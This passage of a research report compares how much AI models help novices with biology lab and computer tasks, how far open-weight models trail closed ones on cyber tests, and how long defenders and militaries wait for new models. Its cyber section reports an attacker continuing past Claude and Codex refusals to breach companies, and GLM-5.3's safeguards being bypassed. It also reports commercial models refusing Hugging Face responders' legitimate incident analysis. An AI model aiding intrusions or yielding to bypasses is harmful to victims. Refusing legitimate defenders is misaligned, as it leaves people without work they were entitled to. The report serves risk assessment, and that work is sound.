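Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they couldn't ask anyone for help. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

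Three of the five tasks were core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
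|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059.

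### What so few completions can show

The organisers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few completions, the trial could easily miss a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

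The main result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence on whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI probably helped a little and is unlikely to have raised the chance of success more than about 2.6-fold. They added this analysis after the trial, which usually calls for some caution, but the other models they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

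Four of the tasks were also divided into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. Still, the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at that task. This difference was statistically significant, but the comparison was one of several and excluded 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions.

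AI did not lead to more completions within the trial, but it seems to have helped people get started and get further. That progress could matter a great deal to a student with a year to learn.

### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most experts. Before anyone knew them, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Of these, 30 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes their answers.

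| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the completion rate. The virologists were the least accurate, and their forecast for the AI group was nearly eight times too high. Most of their error came from overestimating how well novices would do even without AI. Their forecasts imply that AI would raise the completion rate by a third, very close to the 32% increase that Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated for the core tasks. People who have done this work for years may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, so their median could easily have been different.

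Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, who now knew the results, answered a second survey. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecast for 2026 is probably too low. It is barely above the internet group's result in 2025, so it allows for almost no benefit from AI, even though the models have improved and the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks.

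### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found, by contrast, that AI-assisted novices outscored experts on three of four benchmarks. The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the study on 26 February 2026, eight days after the Active Site results. Its 57 participants also had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, but they worked entirely on computers. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people who could program typically did one longer task each.

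The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in the share of correct answers, which more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%.

On the virology test where o3 had done so well, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts beat the assisted novices only in molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%, but the best model scored 49.2% by itself. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so they might have done better under normal working conditions.

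Assisted novices did better when they deferred more to the models. Many lost points by not accepting a good answer when they had one, much as users did in the medical trial.

The exception was a task in which the researchers gave both groups a scientific paper containing much of what they needed. The group with models scored slightly lower, at 53.4% compared with 58.2% for the group without them. Some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. But the result suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding the right information, which matters less when a person already has it.

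### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

Three people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group, which did not have o1. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three successes but describes only two.

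Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are hard to compare with Active Site's. The researchers think the task may have been too easy to show uplift, since AI can't help much with a task people can already do.

The observations of how volunteers used the models are more useful than the success rates. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its answers were too detailed and slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that small trials should focus on how people succeed or fail with a model rather than aim for statistical significance.

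### Why the results differ

The study of computer tasks and the Active Site trial both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and other models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain why AI helped so much more on the computer tasks.

Part of the explanation is the same as for medical exams, whose questions already state the important facts. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong and then work out which details to tell the model. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, which might have shown the model something they didn't know how to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

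The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this term combines skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. These estimates come from the experience of scientists at SecureBio, not from an experiment.

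The Active Site results partly support them. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that can be solved on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) examined this puzzle more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them before starting bench work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials but only 12 produced the right DNA, so most of them seemed to have failed at the practical work.

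According to the participants' notebooks, many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 went wrong in the planning, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, so the success rate for the practical work was 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. Many of the planning mistakes came from the models, which often gave incorrect advice.

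If better models had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed this task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because the people who found a good plan in 2025 were probably more able than the others. Even so, about 35 of the 60 would have failed with correct advice, so practical skill was also an obstacle.

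Limited time may also have affected the results. The sessions added up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and participants weren't allowed to study at home. Jia and colleagues estimate that this is enough time to learn the basic techniques but may not be enough to run a long procedure reliably. More time might have let the AI group turn its lead in the intermediate steps into completions, or it might equally have let the internet group catch up.

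### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models would probably have helped the participants more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They concluded that the models in the trial gave less help than a current one could have (quoted in Turner, *November 2026 links*, 2026). But they tested only the models' advice, and nobody has tested whether novices can now carry it out.

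Recent benchmarks suggest that models still have trouble with some of the judgements laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

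*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) similarly found that models did well when they had to draw conclusions from evidence and worse when they had to judge which approach an expert would consider best. A novice would struggle to make up for this weakness, because giving the model the right hint requires already knowing much of the answer.

These scores don't show how much a person would achieve with a model's help. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, says that it doesn't measure whether models improve results at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that real laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss these. OpenAI's new benchmark uses raw data instead, but it tests only the agent.

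The evidence therefore sets a lower limit on the usability lag but no upper limit. In August 2025, several months after o3 beat the virologists, about 95% of novices with AI still couldn't complete the core tasks in the time they had. The lag may have ended since then, or it may continue for years if practical skill is the main obstacle.

### Trials that describe old models

Active Site published its results 180 days after the trial ended. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days, so the results mostly describe models that their developers had replaced before publication. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of the mistakes appeared in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were available.

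The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, was even further behind OpenAI's latest models. It tested o1, which OpenAI had followed with o3 and then GPT-5.

Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for a trial like this. The METR essay suggests running large trials about every six months and using the results to check whether benchmarks are a good guide between trials. The organisers could also recruit new participants continuously and have them use each new model as it appears.

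Finding the time and skilled staff for a laboratory trial with novices is harder than finding the money. The Active Site trial kept a team of four busy for more than a year, and few people have the skills to run one. It cost $1.9 million, while the essay estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Later trials should be quicker to set up because organisers can reuse much of the design.

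A trial every six months would still leave each new model untested for a while. According to the essay, this is acceptable for closed models, because the developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. By the time Active Site published its results, open models had probably caught up with the tested models on many public benchmarks, if they were trailing by their usual several months.

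METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a faster kind of trial. Participants had eight hours to speed up a computer program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. A biological version could compare new and old models in the same way, but it would take longer, because even the simple Los Alamos task involved growing bacteria overnight.

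Old trials are still partly useful. Before the Active Site trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI. Its figure of 6.6% is now a baseline for judging later results, but only under similar conditions. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, which made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. The ban on asking other people for help made it harder.

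### Uplift for trained people

Studying novices may be a poor way to get early warning of misuse, because AI models may help people with some training long before they help beginners. Someone with a biology degree who lacks one technique can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put people with graduate degrees in charge of its biological programme, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior government scientist.

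The best argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If the same tiny fraction of each group wanted to cause harm, nearly all of those people would be novices, and even a small increase in their chance of success could matter. Experts also have less to gain from AI because they can already do more of the work without it.

The limited evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In a 2024 test by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic found a clearer benefit in 2026, when biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans had flaws. Trained scientists may also face a delay before AI becomes useful at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but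 not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that measures uplift for experts. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and their experience varies so much that two random groups may not be comparable unless both are large. A trial could avoid this problem by comparing each expert's work on one task with AI to their work on a similar task without it, with half of them starting with AI. However, those who started with AI could use what they learned from it in the second task, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was.

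## Cyber attack and defence by people with little skill

An AI agent can do the whole job of breaking into a computer system, because all of the work takes place on computers. A beginner with a hacking agent may only have to state a goal, whereas one in a laboratory has to carry out a model's advice by hand. The usability lag has already ended for some attacks. In the first half of 2026, an attacker with little skill used agents built on closed models to break into at least 14 companies.

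The best open-weight models trail closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tests, a slightly longer lag than on most general benchmarks. No provider can monitor or withdraw these open-weight models.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, was 4 to 7 months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

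The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need.

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
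| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

These levels describe the tasks, not the people using the model. AISI didn't test whether a data analyst with no security training could get the same result from a model that solves an expert-level task.

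The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. A model starts with access to the network and must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

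V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best at cyber tasks even then. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models, and AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months describes only the best open model.

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on single tasks that both solved every time. AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so real costs may differ, but the price of a model is unlikely to discourage many attackers.

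AISI did not try to tune the open models for these tests, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than a well-defended company's, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This applies to open and closed models alike, so it casts more doubt on whether either would succeed in a real attack than on the lag between them.

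Two other measurements gave similar results. According to a copy of the newsletter Import AI on 4o4-ai, one study found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind. The researchers rated tasks by how long they take human experts, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the times. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours.

In October 2026, Barry and a colleague at Epoch AI published an estimated lag of 6 to 7 months for open models, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for cyber tasks. The best open model on this index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure is not evidence that open models fell further behind after July. All three estimates are compatible with a lag of about half a year.

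### Why the lag is longer for long attacks

This is partly because a model that lacks one skill may fail only one or two of the 70 separate tasks, while in a chain of 32 steps the same weakness can block every later step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" as far as step 11, then stalled.

AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the knowledge for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The second explanation would fit Lambert's observation that open models are worse than closed ones at handling very long inputs. If that explanation is right, a better harness might help, for example by recording what the agent has already tried.

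The timing of model releases may also exaggerate the difference. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so an open model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 can appear three months further behind. AISI also has far fewer networks than single tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

Still, other tests of long attacks support the same conclusion. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once when the security company Irregular tested it. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An expert might notice and correct that, but a beginner relying on the agent to know what to do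 probably would not.

Open models are also closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether they can build exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. An exploit usually takes several steps that all have to work, so the gap looks like a smaller version of the problem on AISI's networks. A planner who saw only the CyberGym scores would wrongly conclude that the lag had disappeared.

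### What low-skilled attackers have done

The most detailed evidence comes from an attacker's records. In 2026, the owner of a hacked server downloaded the files the attacker had left on it and gave them to OALABS, a group of security researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and some with OpenAI's Codex. The files record break-ins at 14 or more companies.

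The attacker often typed only a vague request and let the agent work out the rest. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as concluding that the agent supplied much of the technique "that the attacker appeared to lack". He also made mistakes that an experienced criminal would avoid. He asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name and later revealed his home internet address to it.

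He could run agents on a remote server, so he was not a complete beginner. In AISI's terms, he was probably closer to a technical non-expert than to an ordinary member of the public. There is clear evidence that he succeeded in breaking into a company, but the logs contain no proof that he made any money.

The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the attacks in the logs began in February 2026, and OALABS published its findings in June. A person with little security training was breaking into companies with Opus 4.5 somewhere between two and seven months after its release. This interval is only part of the usability lag as defined here, because nobody had established when a model first matched human attackers at this work.

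We can estimate the delay for open models by combining this case with AISI's results. GLM-5.2 reached Opus 4.5's level on the simulated networks in June 2026, so an attacker who wanted a comparable model that no provider could switch off had to wait about seven months. OALABS thinks less restricted models, such as Kimi, could probably have done the same work. However, the attacker also had a well-made harness in Claude Code, and someone who downloads only an open model's weights has to find a substitute.

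The closed models' safeguards did little to stop him. Across all sessions, Claude blocked his requests nine times and Codex once, and he usually managed to continue. OALABS argues against much stricter refusals because they would most harm legitimate security testers, who make very similar requests.

One case can't show how much AI helped. People with little skill broke into computers long before AI, using programs that others had written, and this attacker might have broken into some of his targets that way. Cases like this also come to light because an attacker succeeded and was careless. People who tried the same thing and failed are much less likely to appear in a report.

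In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion campaign that relied on Claude Code. In mid-September, it detected an espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out attacks itself. The attackers chose roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which would have had skilled staff, so the campaign shows when agents became useful for attacks but not when beginners could use them.

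In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described individuals who had each kept up campaigns against several victims. It judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Together with the OALABS case, this suggests that agents became good enough for low-skilled attackers between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

Tests by the security company Forescout fit that timing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 93% of the models Forescout tested in 2025 failed to develop exploits. In 2026, half of the tested models could produce a working exploit on their own. The two best were Opus 4.6, a closed model, and Kimi K2.5, an open one, and neither needed complicated prompts any more. Forescout concluded that inexperienced attackers could use them, but did not test this with inexperienced people.

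Most of the known attackers use closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that this was true of hackers of all skill levels in a study by Cisco's security research group, Talos. But Talos worked from records that cloud-based tools had left on attackers' computers, so the study would probably miss anyone running an open model on their own machine. This makes it weak evidence that criminals avoid open models, though it is still good evidence that closed models' safeguards fail to stop some misuse.

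### From published fixes to working attacks

When a software maker publishes a security fix, anyone who studies it may be able to work out the flaw it repairs. Users are exposed until the fix reaches them. This used to matter less because writing an exploit took rare skills and a lot of time. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

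In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI tested how quickly GLM-5.3 could write exploits from public security fixes. They gave it up to 48 hours for each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It succeeded against all six, once in only 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but the $1,000 cost excludes their preparation. They spent more than $100,000 in total, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated their work in October. The remaining lag for beginners depends on when somebody packages the whole setup as a tool, as volunteers did for image generators. Any number of people could then use it without repeating the skilled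 preparation.

The result also may not apply to other software. Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had done similar work earlier in the year. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council reported that it had turned recently published fixes into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. About four months passed between that result and Epoch's, which is close to the lag AISI found on single tasks. The comparison is rough because Anthropic attempted a list of individual fixes, while Epoch only needed one successful attack on each version of the browser.

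### Delays for defenders

Defenders also have a usability lag, which can be longer than the attackers'. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose responders turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers.

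Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that AI reduced the analysis from days to hours. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company.

Hugging Face put GLM-5.2 to practical use only about a month after its weights became public, but the model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The agent that broke in had been running on OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released, so the defenders had to work with a less capable model than the attacker had.

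Hugging Face is also an unusually well-prepared victim, with its own hardware and staff who work with open models every day. A reader of the disclosure asked whether a small organisation could do the same analysis with a model like Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers are enough to run GLM-5.2. Neither reader had tested these setups on a similar incident, and for most small firms, learning to use any of these models during an emergency would take the most time.

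Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That way, the delay Commey describes between publication and effective use passes before an attack. A hospital that installs an open model in a quiet month and practises on old logs could start using it within hours of an attack. If it starts preparing only after the attack, it has to find hardware, install the model and learn its weaknesses while its systems are down.

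Providers could also shorten the delay by giving responders a verified way around the safeguards. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Diana Kelley points out that no frontier provider offered one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do let organisations register for their most capable cyber models. Registration only helps companies that complete it before they urgently need access.

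Finding a flaw quickly is of limited use if nobody repairs it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Aspen Digital observes that new models find vulnerabilities much faster and in much greater numbers but have not sped up repairs to match. People still have to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it.

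Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. If a fix becomes public the day after one weekly update, users wait six days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to ordinary users faster, neither of which requires the defender to have a better model.

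People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open releases of dangerous capabilities, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Delangue's argument works better for large online services, where one team can protect every customer at once, than for thousands of hospitals and small firms that each have to install their own updates.

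### Forecasts of an open model like Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and called it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. At first, only selected defenders could use it. The announcement led many people to ask when a similar model would be available for anyone to download. Forecasts that spring included 6 to 12 months and 6 to 18 months. A post on the security blog Embrace The Red, summarised by daily.dev, gave 12 to 18 months.

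Counting from the announcement, the first forecast covers October 2026 to April 2027, the second extends to October 2027, and the third begins in April 2027. By early December 2026, eight months had passed since the announcement.

AISI described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. It warned that its estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months didn't predict how soon open models would repeat these jumps. The open models in that estimate had only caught up with closed models from before the jumps. In the summer, Epoch AI also wrote that open models did not yet have this level of ability.

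Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while security partners tested it. The weights were therefore due less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with capabilities like Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own releases are safer. They describe both models as good at building complete exploits but don't establish that the two are equally good, so GLM-5.3 could still be noticeably weaker.

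Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was not equal to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months before August, which means January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. The ExploitBench results are harder to interpret because Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later model. An open model could score well below Mythos 5 and still match the Preview.

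Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed more of the gap. Moonshot published its weights in November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, and Ament and colleagues thought from early benchmark data that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Raschka measured a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but used a general index, which is a poor substitute for a cyber test. GLM-5.2, for example, rivalled newer closed models at other kinds of work but was still behind them at hacking.

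Whether the forecasts were right therefore depends on what counts as a match. Within five months, sooner than any of the forecasts, an open model could find flaws about as well as the best closed models and build some serious exploits. After eight months, there was still no clear evidence of a match on difficult exploits and long attacks, so the forecast of 6 to 12 months could still prove right. The forecast of 12 to 18 months looks too long for most purposes, though nobody can rule it out for the hardest attacks.

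### Was GLM-5.2 already an emergency?

In June 2026, before GLM-5.3 appeared, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that some security researchers feared GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper and available to many more people. The article described GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at about half the cost.

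The best argument for treating this as an emergency is that nobody can take back a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. On this view, waiting for proof of harm makes little sense, because by then the model will be on thousands of computers.

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took the opposite view after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that the evidence didn't justify the level of alarm about open models. One practical reason for doubt was that running a model on the scale of Mythos would cost, at a guess, $10,000 a day.

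Government tests of GLM-5.2 mostly supported Lambert. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. It was also weaker than Opus 4.8, so the comparison in Axios did not hold for hacking. An attacker with little skill had already been using Opus 4.5 successfully in February, so GLM-5.2 made an existing danger harder to monitor rather than introducing a new kind.

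The cost argument is less convincing now. Hosting companies charge by the token, so an attacker doesn't have to rent a cluster of accelerators for a day. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, and Epoch's successful attacks with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each.

Open models then improved quickly. CAISI found that Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, was already better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Lambert called it a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities, in a post quoted in a news article on traeai. This is consistent with his earlier view that people are declaring an emergency too soon.

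GLM-5.3 gives more reason for alarm than GLM-5.2 did. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against the Claude models tested. Epoch's researchers met no refusals from GLM-5.3 while building their exploits. But these researchers were experts with a large budget, and the low-skilled attacker in OALABS's logs used closed models, so the evidence on beginners and the evidence on open models still come from different cases.

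## Armed forces and the time from release to use

Soldiers have to wait until somebody approves a new model for military networks, while criminals can use it as soon as it comes out. In 2026, one new commercial model took about two months to reach US Department of Defense staff, and another took six. Open-weight developers usually match a closed model's benchmark scores in three to six months, so an adversary may be able to download an equally good model at about the time the department's staff get theirs.

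### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the name the Defense Department has used since 2025. In it, he ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that allows "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models, so a supplier with slow updates could lose to one with a slightly weaker model but faster updates.

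Hegseth also targeted the rules that cause delays. He listed security approvals, testing, certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing among the "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Any part of the department that refuses a data request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

The 30 days end when a model is deployed, so they leave out the time staff need to learn what it can do.

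### When staff got each model

GenAI.mil is a website where the Department of War's roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026.

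| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | about 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | by 10 July 2026 | after 31 August 2026 | more than 52 days |

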